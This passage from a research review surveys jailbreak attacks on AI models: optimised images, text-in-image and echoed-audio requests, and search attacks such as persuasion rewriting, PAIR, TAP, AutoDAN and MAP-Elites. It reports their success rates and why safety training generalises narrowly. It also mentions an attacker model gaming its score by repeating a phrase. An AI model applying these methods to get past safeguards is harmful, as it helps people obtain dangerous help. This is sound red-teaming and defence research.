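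*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar remedy, which restricts the patterns in the picture and targets the meaning of an answer rather than its exact words. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested pictures made on the open model Qwen-VL against closed models released in 2024. Averaged over four benchmarks, the attack succeeded on 17.0% of requests to GPT-4o, 29.6% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. An older image attack succeeded on between 5.9% and 11.6%.

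*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the finding that images do not transfer. The researchers started with two pictures that each jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B. When they blended the two in a straight line, only 12 of 21 intermediate pictures worked, but all 21 worked along a curved path that they optimised. They conclude that successful pictures form a connected region rather than isolated points. That region could still be very narrow, so the result is compatible with the fragility that Lin and colleagues measured.

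Zhang and colleagues then searched along such paths for pictures that would work on other models. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over 13 topics.

| Input | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Request in plain text | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| FORCE picture made on Qwen3-VL | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Jailbreak Connectivity picture made on Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 78.6% |
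| The same, without the classifier that predicts refusals | 39.3% | 55.6% |

Jailbreak Connectivity is only partly a transfer attack, because the researchers trained two small classifiers for each target on that model's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicted whether the model would answer, and the other predicted whether the answer would be harmful. Removing the first classifier lowered the attack's success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points. FORCE uses no such classifiers, so its success rates of 66% and 75% are better evidence that image attacks now transfer between some independently developed models.

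The tests also differ in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues required one image to work on many requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues tailored images to individual requests in their main comparison. In a smaller test of a single universal image, again with the classifiers' help, 34 of 40 requests succeeded on Qwen3-VL and 22 on InternVL3.5. Newer models may also represent images more similarly to one another than 2024 models did. Gupta and colleagues suggested that representations might converge as models grow, which would make transfer easier, but confirming this would require comparing the models' representations.

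In tests from September and October 2026, the same method succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the 13 topics, such as financial advice and political lobbying, are far from the seriously harmful help that refusal training mainly targets. The rates were lower on illegal activity, at 20.6% and 29.9%, but about 44% for both models on malware. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 as the judge but did not attack it.

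### Pictures of words and distorted speech

An attacker can also work without optimisation. FigStep, a 2023 attack, puts the harmful request in an image as text and adds a harmless text prompt. Audio attacks use a synthetic voice to speak the request, sometimes with altered speed, pitch or volume, or added echo.

Optimised noise means nothing to a person and may depend on the details of one model, but a picture of words keeps its meaning, so any model that can read it can recover the request. The private representations that block optimised images are therefore much less of an obstacle to pictures of words. A model that reads pictures badly could become more exposed as its reading improves.

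The difference also affects defences. Qi and colleagues cleaned their optimised pictures by adding random noise and then restoring them with an image generator. For pictures optimised with a limit of 64, this cut the share of toxic replies in one benchmark from 67.2% to between 30% and 39%, close to the 34.8% for an ordinary picture. The same treatment would probably leave large printed words legible.

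*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested simple transformations on seven models released in 2024 and 2025. Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o received images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o received recordings. GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The most striking results came from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with about 100 prompts for each attack.

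On these requests, FigStep succeeded up to 75% of the time on the Llama 4 models, and a version that splits up the key words reached 89%. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were more resistant, with peak attack success rates of 17% to 24%. Plain synthetic speech succeeded on 19% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% of requests to the audio version of GPT-4o. With an added echo, the rate rose to 74% on the GPT-4o audio model and was 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

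Kumar and colleagues summarise the gap as 0% success in text against 75% in audio. The 75% is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not among the four models that received pictures, and the paper documents text tests only for those four. The nearest match is GPT-4o, with 0% in text and 74% in audio, but the researchers used an August 2024 version for text and a separate audio model from October 2024. Adding the echo raised audio success from 25% to 74%, which is firmer evidence because the same model received the same requests both times.

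The paper also claims that Llama 4 is vulnerable to pictures but robust to audio, and that Gemini is the reverse. But its lists of tested models include Llama 4 only for pictures and Gemini only for audio, so it documents no test of Llama 4 on audio or of Gemini on pictures. It also reports that picture attacks on Gemini succeed 40% to 45% of the time, which would hardly count as resistance. Two models from the same company provide better evidence that robustness is uneven. On about 30 spoken requests concerning child sexual exploitation, changing the speed of the audio succeeded 63.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while every transformation stayed below 25% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

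Harmful requests shown as text in images still work on newer models, though less often than on Llama 4. Zhang and colleagues measured FigStep's success rate at 17.3% on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and colleagues cite 36% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023. The GPT-4V and GPT-5.6 tests used different requests and judges, so the drop in FigStep's success rate does not measure how much OpenAI's models have improved.

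### Why a refusal learned in text can fail elsewhere

Refusal training on text changes how a model responds to the internal vectors that text produces. A picture or a voice can produce different vectors with the same meaning as the text, so the model may not respond to them in the same way.

When developers add vision to a language model, they often train it again on tasks with pictures, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that this can accidentally remove some of its safety training. This can explain only part of the vulnerability to image attacks. MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged, so without a picture the model refuses exactly as Vicuna does, but Qi and colleagues' optimised picture still jailbroke it.

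For optimised noise, a likelier reason is that pictures can produce vectors that no text can. A text attacker is limited to a fixed vocabulary, whereas the projector's output can fall anywhere between and beyond the vectors for real words. Safety training on text contains no examples from those regions. Qi and colleagues' results fit this account. Of the three models they tested, a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 had the strongest safety training. With an ordinary picture, 9.2% of its replies to a set of provocative prompts were toxic, far fewer than for the other two. An optimised picture raised the share to 52.3%.

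Readable pictures and distorted speech don't rely on optimised vectors, so their success needs another explanation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse familiar patterns of text or sound instead of the underlying meaning. The echo's effect supports this, because it changed the sound without changing the words. However, the researchers used commercial interfaces and did not examine the models' activations. A separate filter that checks only typed text would produce a similar gap.

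Models often still refuse harmful requests that arrive as images or sound. For everyday kinds of harm, such as hate speech and illegal weapons, most of the audio transformations succeeded less than 10% of the time. FigStep's best success rate on Llama 4 was 9.1% for those requests, against 75% for requests about weapons of mass destruction. Kumar and colleagues think that developers have trained models more heavily on the everyday categories. If so, refusals can carry over from text to images and sound, but much less reliably on specialised subjects, where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

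## Attacks that search by rewriting and selection

A search attack needs only the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues describe nearly all adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the target's response to each, selects the promising ones and updates whatever produces the next batch. GCG also follows this loop, proposing token swaps and using the loss as the score, while search attacks usually propose rewritten prompts and use a judge's score.

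### Persuasion without feedback

The simplest of these attacks rewrites a request without using the model's reply to improve it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other social sciences, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rephrase any harmful request using a given technique. They sent 33,600 rewritten prompts, covering 42 requests, to an ordinary copy of GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 in plain form. Appeals to logic or authority worked more than 60% of the time on some subjects, while threats did worse. The best technique varied with the subject, so blocking one or two techniques would not solve the problem.

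In a second test, on 50 other requests, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on prompts that had already succeeded. They then tried the 40 techniques on each request until one worked. Within three passes, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama 2, 86% to GPT-3.5 and 88% to GPT-4, but on none to Claude 1 or Claude 2. GCG matched its success rate on GPT-3.5 but failed completely on GPT-4.

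Ten passes raised the success rates on Llama 2 and the GPT models to between 92% and 94%. Ten passes allow 400 prompts per request, whereas *CRaFT* (2026) uses only five persuasive rewrites, so success rates for "persuasion" in different papers can be based on very different numbers of attempts.

### Refinement and tree search

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) adds feedback. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had an attacker model write a prompt and a judge decide whether the target's reply was a jailbreak. If not, the attacker model received the prompt, the reply and the verdict, noted what to improve and tried again. The target received each prompt without any record of earlier attempts. PAIR ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it used at most 90 queries per request, compared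 with about 256,000 for GCG.

PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to Vicuna, 73% to Gemini Pro, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2. The researchers judged success with Llama Guard, a safety classifier they chose because it rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak. But in their tests it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators identified, so the true rates may be higher.

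PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and in very long conversations the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Much of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from starting 30 separate conversations rather than from refining prompts over many rounds.

TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses feedback more selectively. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, set up each round as follows:

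1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no prompt scores 10, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning. The table compares the two on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

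| Target | PAIR, success | TAP, success | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 55.0 | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4% | 60.0 | 66.4 |

Branching accounts for most of the improvement. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48% without branching, even with 40 runs per request. When TAP branched but did not remove off-topic prompts, its success rate fell from 84% to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can fill the ten places and displace every remaining request for the harmful content.

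Llama 2 seems much less robust to gradient attacks than to search attacks in one comparison but not in another, so the gap can't be treated as a fixed property of the model. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG, a gradient attack, and 4% for TAP, a search attack. They took the GCG figure from Chao and colleagues, whose main results now put GCG at 2% and PAIR, another search attack, at 4%. Those results use different requests and Llama Guard as the judge.

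### Populations of prompts

A genetic algorithm keeps many prompts at once and combines them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, began with a handwritten jailbreak and had a language model write variants of it to form the first population. In each generation the best few prompts survive unchanged. The algorithm draws the other parents at random, with probabilities that depend on their fitness scores S:

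P(i) = exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₘ)].

In AutoDAN, a prompt that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. Some pairs of parents exchange sentences (crossover), and a language model rewrites some of the offspring (mutation). AutoDAN also works on single words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. *CRaFT* ran AutoDAN as a baseline with a population of 16 prompts for 100 steps.

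The rule for choosing parents can greatly affect an attack's success. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) reports the original experiments on GPTFuzzer, the template-mutating attack in Hong and colleagues' tests. The best template succeeded 60% of the time with the normal selection rule but only 29% when the algorithm took parents in turn. Using one type of mutation instead of several also made the attack much weaker.

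Nasr and colleagues found that their genetic attack on published defences was less sensitive to such choices. They tried two evolutionary algorithms and doubted that the choice had much effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of past attempts, with the target's responses and a critic's comments, before writing new attempts. A capable model that can read why an attempt failed may depend less on the selection rule than random mutation does.

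### One generation of MAP-Elites

When a search ranks all prompts by a single score, the population can fill up with variations of the current best. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a harmfulness score can keep selecting the same effective kind of attack. MAP-Elites avoids this by sorting candidates into a grid of types and keeping the best one in each cell. Mouret and Clune introduced it as a general search method in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

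*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to jailbreaks, using a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid with a third dimension, the way the attack encodes its text.

The following invented example uses a grid of two topics and three styles, which makes six cells. The judge scores replies from 1 to 10, and each generation produces three new prompts.

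| Cell | Best score before | New prompt's score | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A, role-play | 8 | none | 8 |
| Topic A, persuasion | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Topic A, encoded text | empty | 4 | 4 |
| Topic B, role-play | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Topic B, persuasion | 6 | none | 6 |
| Topic B, encoded text | 1 | none | 1 |

For each new prompt, the algorithm picks a parent prompt at random from the filled cells and chooses a different cell as the destination, favouring empty or low-scoring cells. A language model then rewrites the parent to fit the destination's topic and style. The target model answers the new prompt, and the judge scores the reply.

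The first parent is the role-play prompt for topic A, which scored 8. Its rewritten version for topic B scores 5 and replaces the prompt that scored 2. The second parent is the persuasion prompt for topic B. Its version for topic A scores only 2, so the algorithm discards it and keeps the existing prompt. The third parent is again the role-play prompt for topic A, which the algorithm turns into encoded text. The result scores 4 and fills the empty cell.

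The highest score in the archive is still 8, so a search that kept only its best prompt would have discarded all three new prompts. MAP-Elites keeps two of them, a better attack on topic B and the first encoded-text attack on topic A, and either can become a parent in the next generation.

Samvelyan and colleagues changed the scoring step so that a judge compares the new reply directly with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. On a fixed scale, once a prompt has the top score, no better prompt can outscore it. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search generated and selected these prompts, so the percentages are not comparable with success rates on a fixed list of requests.

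The attack did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch, and also when each cell could use only its own previous prompt as a parent. So an attack of one type can be a useful starting point for an attack of another type. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to AI agents, similarly reports that methods had little success when they used only their own past attempts or feedback within one cell.

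### Why a diverse archive is useful

A developer who knows only the strongest attack can block it and remain unaware of the others. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares five attack methods on Llama 3 8B, using a grid of behaviours and a score on which anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Each method's best prompt scored 1.0, but MAP-Elites reached 63% of the grid's cells, PAIR 61%, TAP 42%, GCG 7% and random search 5%.

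A method can reach more cells than another yet find fewer weaknesses. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR reached 395 cells and found unsafe behaviour in 73 of them, while MAP-Elites reached 227 and found it in 146. On GPT-5-mini, no method scored above 0.5, even with 15,000 queries.

The cell labels also help developers decide what to fix. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each attack with its strategy and encoding so defenders can group related weaknesses. A string of GCG tokens gives them little information for doing this.

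A grid can only separate types that its designer thought of, and the original algorithm cannot add new ones during the search. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeping a single prompt per cell also limits diversity. Prompts in different cells may still resemble each other, so *T-MAP* also measures how much they vary in wording, meaning and the actions they produce. The method in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* has no grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

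The archive contains only readable prompts, so a model could resist every attack in it and still be vulnerable to attacks that use optimised tokens or altered images.

### A judge's score instead of a loss

GCG minimises the loss on a fixed opening. Most search attacks try to maximise the expected score

F(x) = E[J(P, R)],

where x is the prompt sent to the target, R is the reply, P is the original harmful request and J is the judge's score. The expectation is there because the same prompt can produce different replies. A reply that opens by agreeing and then gives no useful help should score badly, so a search attack avoids the main weakness of GCG's objective.

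The disadvantage is that the score carries less information than the loss, which can change with every token swap. Two flat refusals may both score 1 even if the model came close to answering one of the prompts. Nasr and colleagues warn that with a yes-or-no score, the algorithm cannot measure progress and the attack does little better than random search. They therefore gave the model writing the prompts both a score from 1 to 10 and the target's response. In PAIR, the judge gives only a yes or no, but the attacker model also reads the full reply.

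In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) changed PAIR's judge while keeping the attacker model fixed. Better judges were better at picking out the most successful prompt, but the share of requests broken by at least one of 25 attempts barely changed, so the judge had little effect on the prompts PAIR produced. That may not hold for TAP or MAP-Elites, where the judge's scores also decide which prompts are kept and used to generate new ones.

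An optimiser can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. Nasr and colleagues saw this with an attack that used reinforcement learning, which updates the attacker model's weights as well as its prompts. The attacker had to make the target output a chosen phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked all their reported successes by hand.

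An attack's objective and its search method are separate choices. AutoDAN's fitness score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so AutoDAN, unlike most search attacks, needs the target model's token probabilities. Conversely, Geisler and colleagues' gradient attack optimised a judge's score. If a model resists GCG but not TAP, the cause may be the attacks' different objectives rather than their search methods.

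### Fluent prompts and filters for strange text

Because a language model writes them, the prompts in a search attack usually read like ordinary text. This defeats a simple defence against GCG, a filter that measures perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n).

Random-looking suffixes have very high perplexity. Chao and colleagues set a filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests, then replayed attacks prepared without the filter. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. PAIR's rate fell from 48% to 40% on GPT-4 and from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5, so fluent prompts don't always get past such a filter.

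Fluent prompts can also transfer better between models. PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna succeeded 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% on each for GCG suffixes. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, at 57% against 52%. Neither attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on Llama 2 or the Claude models. Chao and colleagues suggest that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar data.

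### The capability gap between attacker and target

The strength of a search attack depends on the model that writes the prompts. Panfilov and colleagues measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, since safety-trained models often decline to write jailbreaks. They then used these models to attack 29 targets with PAIR, TAP, persuasion and Crescendo, an attack that spreads a request over several turns. For each pair, they recorded the share of 50 requests on which each attack succeeded within 25 attempts, and kept the highest of the four rates.

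An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores in the social sciences predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because jailbreaking and persuasion draw on similar skills.

For a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve. If a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and target, the capability gap is

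δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)],

and the fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When the attacker and target both score 60%, the curve predicts that attacks succeed on 31% of requests. If the target scores 80% instead, the predicted rate falls to 8%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, it rises to 71%.

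The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 refuses too readily and that Llama 3 8B was trained to resist attacks. Heavy safety training can evidently outweigh a large disadvantage in capability, although later Llama models followed the common trend.

The curve implies that an attacker of fixed ability will become less effective as targets improve. The researchers applied it to human testers, whom they assigned an exam score of 89.8%. On the median curve, such a person would succeed on about 64% of requests to a model scoring 80%, but only 11% of requests to one scoring 95%. But attackers can switch to better models, so each more capable open model increases the risk to systems already in use, whose own capability stays the same. By this reasoning, new targets become safer only if they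 improve faster than the models available to attackers.

Evidence on the most capable targets is limited. The best attacker scored about 62% on the exam, below every closed reasoning model in the study, so the experiments never tested those models against an equally capable attacker. More capable models also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training, and exam scores cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

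Zeng and colleagues had suggested the opposite trend for persuasion, in which stronger models understand the appeal better and give in more often. They pointed to the early passes, where the attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. After three passes the difference was one request out of 50, and after ten the success rate was slightly higher on GPT-3.5. Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment fits the capability-gap account better, since tree search lost most of its success when a weaker model wrote the injections.

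All four attacks in the capability study rewrite text. The strength of optimised noise in an image does not depend on how well a model can write, so a target that has become more capable than the models that search for attacks on it could remain just as vulnerable to a perturbation attack.

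## The view that safety training learns particular attacks

If safety training teaches a model to recognise particular attacks, its resistance should weaken as requests become less like its training examples. Training against handwritten role-play prompts would then protect it from role-play, but not necessarily from optimised suffixes, altered pictures or rewritten prompts.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

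Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these goals in conflict. One of the paper's attacks told the model to begin its reply with an opening that made a refusal unlikely. It worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced that opening with a plain greeting.

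The second reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it can understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it could not read them. Greater capability therefore made GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to this attack, and the researchers expected each new skill to give attackers another way to phrase a request.

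Only mismatched generalisation directly predicts that robustness will depend on which attacks were included in training. Competing objectives could cause a model to fail even on a familiar attack, if the pressure to comply is strong enough.

Claude v1.3 is the paper's best example of narrow robustness. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The most effective role-play prompt got GPT-4 to comply with 75% of 32 requests and Claude with none. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format, which suggests it had learned to recognise the role-play rather than the harm. Yet a combination of simple techniques succeeded on 84% of the requests to Claude, and for every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

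### Which attacks the two mechanisms explain

Wei and colleagues tested only text prompts, without optimised suffixes. The 2024 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* applies the same two mechanisms to models that accept images. The table extends them to the three attack families.

| Attack | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | The usual target is an agreeing opening, which makes a later refusal unlikely | Safety training contains few random-looking strings |
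| Optimised noise in an image | The attack often has the same target | The image produces internal vectors that no text can |
| Readable picture or distorted speech | Probably a small role | Safety training may cover few requests in this form |
| Search attack | Persuasion and role-play set helpfulness against refusal | The search can find wordings missing from training |

The two mechanisms are almost too easy to apply to these attacks, because after any successful jailbreak someone can say that the training data must have lacked something similar. To predict a failure in advance, researchers would need to know what the training covered, which companies rarely publish. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis. A better test is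 to change the training and measure which attacks the model then resists, as researchers had already done with image classifiers.

### Robustness transfer in image classifiers

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked examples paired with the correct answers. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained each classifier against one type of attack. The five types were three kinds of pixel noise, changes to the image's JPEG representation, and elastic deformation, which warps the image. The researchers then tested each classifier against 32 attacks, covering all five types at several strengths.

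Training against strong warping improved accuracy on strongly warped pictures but reduced it against every other type of attack. Some robustness did transfer. Training against noise with a limit on its overall size gave slightly less protection from per-pixel noise than training against noise with a limit on each pixel, but more protection from everything else. Kang and colleagues also warn that comparing a weak attack of one type with a strong attack of another can falsely suggest that robustness does not transfer, so they tested a range of strengths.

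### A case where resisting one attack requires weakness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that no training method can avoid such a trade-off in a simple case. In this case, a classifier must guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is very small.

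Suppose p₀ = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A single weak feature has the same sign as y only 50.8% of the time, so it is almost useless. But the sum of all the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches y 97.7% of the time. A classifier can do well using either the strong feature or the sum.

A spread attack can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. It shifts each weak feature by that amount towards the other label, which moves its mean from yη to −yη. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, but the attack leaves the strong feature unchanged. A concentrated attack can change the features by a total of 2. It applies the whole change to the strong feature, turning +1 into −1 or the reverse.

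| Classifier uses | No attack | Spread attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

In each row, the accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. Tramèr and Boneh showed that this holds for every possible classifier. When the spread attack alters an input labeled +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak features point to −1. The concentrated attack produces the same pattern when it alters an input labeled −1. The two kinds of altered input have the same distribution but opposite labels, so no classifier can tell them apart.

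Let p be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Then

accuracy under the spread attack = ½p + ½(1 − q),

accuracy under the concentrated attack = ½q + ½(1 − p).

The sum is 1 for any p and q, so every percentage point gained against one attack is lost against the other. The average is 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. An attacker who chooses the best change for each input can do even more damage.

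The trade-off was much milder on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, using noise that was limited either per pixel (spread) or in total change (concentrated). The table shows accuracy under attack. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever type of noise works on each picture.

| Trained against | Spread noise | Concentrated noise | Either |
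|---|---|---|---|
| Spread noise | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Concentrated noise | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against spread noise alone left the classifier very vulnerable to concentrated noise. Training against both fixed most of the problem, but accuracy against each was about four to five percentage points lower than with training against that type alone. However, protection against two attacks did not always extend to mixtures of them. Another classifier, trained against both spread noise and small rotations and shifts, was right 65.7% of the time when the attacker had to choose one type of attack and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them.

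### What carries over to language models

The theorem does not show that a chatbot that resists gradient attacks must be weak against search attacks. The proof requires two attacks that produce the same input with opposite correct answers, but the correct response to a seriously harmful request is to withhold help, whichever kind of attack is used. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would resist every jailbreak.

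A history student and an attacker may send almost the same question about how a weapon was made, and a model that sees only the question cannot always answer one and refuse the other. If language models face an unavoidable trade-off, it is therefore more likely to be between robustness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than between robustness to different attack families.

The idea that robustness depends on which features a model uses does apply to language models. A model that refuses strange-looking text may stop GCG suffixes but miss fluent prompts, much as a classifier that uses the strong feature withstands only the spread attack. But experiments on language models would need to test whether safety training teaches models to rely on such narrow cues. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their results on simple distributions are not evidence that such weaknesses are inevitable in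 practice.

### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any of them worked. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. The number of attempts explains only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o.

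A comparison with GCG shows that two attacks can fare very differently as models change. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded, according to Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes made on Vicuna | 47% | 1% |
| Past-tense requests | 47% | 65% |

GPT-4o resisted the older attack almost completely but was more vulnerable to the new one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch known attacks while leaving models open to others. Because the suffixes came from Vicuna, the 1% success rate is only weak evidence that GPT-4o resists gradient attacks in general.

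They also tested R2D2, an open model that its developers had trained against GCG. The past-tense attack succeeded on 98% of requests. This is evidence that training against GCG gave little protection from a simple change of wording. It is not evidence that the training made R2D2 more vulnerable, because the model already complied with 23% of direct requests.

To test the cause, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They used half of the harmful requests for training and the other half for testing. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%.

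Adding the missing kind of example removed the weakness, which is better evidence for mismatched generalisation than another successful jailbreak would be. The model also learned to refuse past-tense requests about subjects that were not in the training set, which counts against a crude version of the view. Earlier studies found that refusals also generalise across languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who cite these studies, suggest that a model represents the same request similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses, although they did not examine the models' internal activity.

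### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can also be narrow in that it mostly changes the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much training had changed the model's next-token probabilities. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

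If x is a request and h₁, h₂, … are the tokens of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor, even if the second stays close to 1.

Ordinary training data encourages this shortcut. People who write example refusals do not normally give half a harmful answer and then stop. When developers instead reward a model's own replies, a model that always refuses at the start rarely produces harmful openings it could learn to recover from. The training therefore lacks replies that have already started badly, just as it lacked past-tense requests.

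The opening words of a reply could sharply raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a short apology and refusal. The safety-trained version gave no harmful answers when it answered normally, but gave them 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

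Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples in which a reply begins harmfully and switches to a refusal. The 42.1% fell to 2.8%. The training included no GCG suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Resistance can evidently extend beyond the attacks in the training data when different attacks depend on the same weakness, although the protection against GCG was only partial.

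*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites as evidence the 2024 experiments, which used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. Repeating the measurement on a closed commercial model would require access to its token probabilities and to a version without safety training.

### The same requests in a different style

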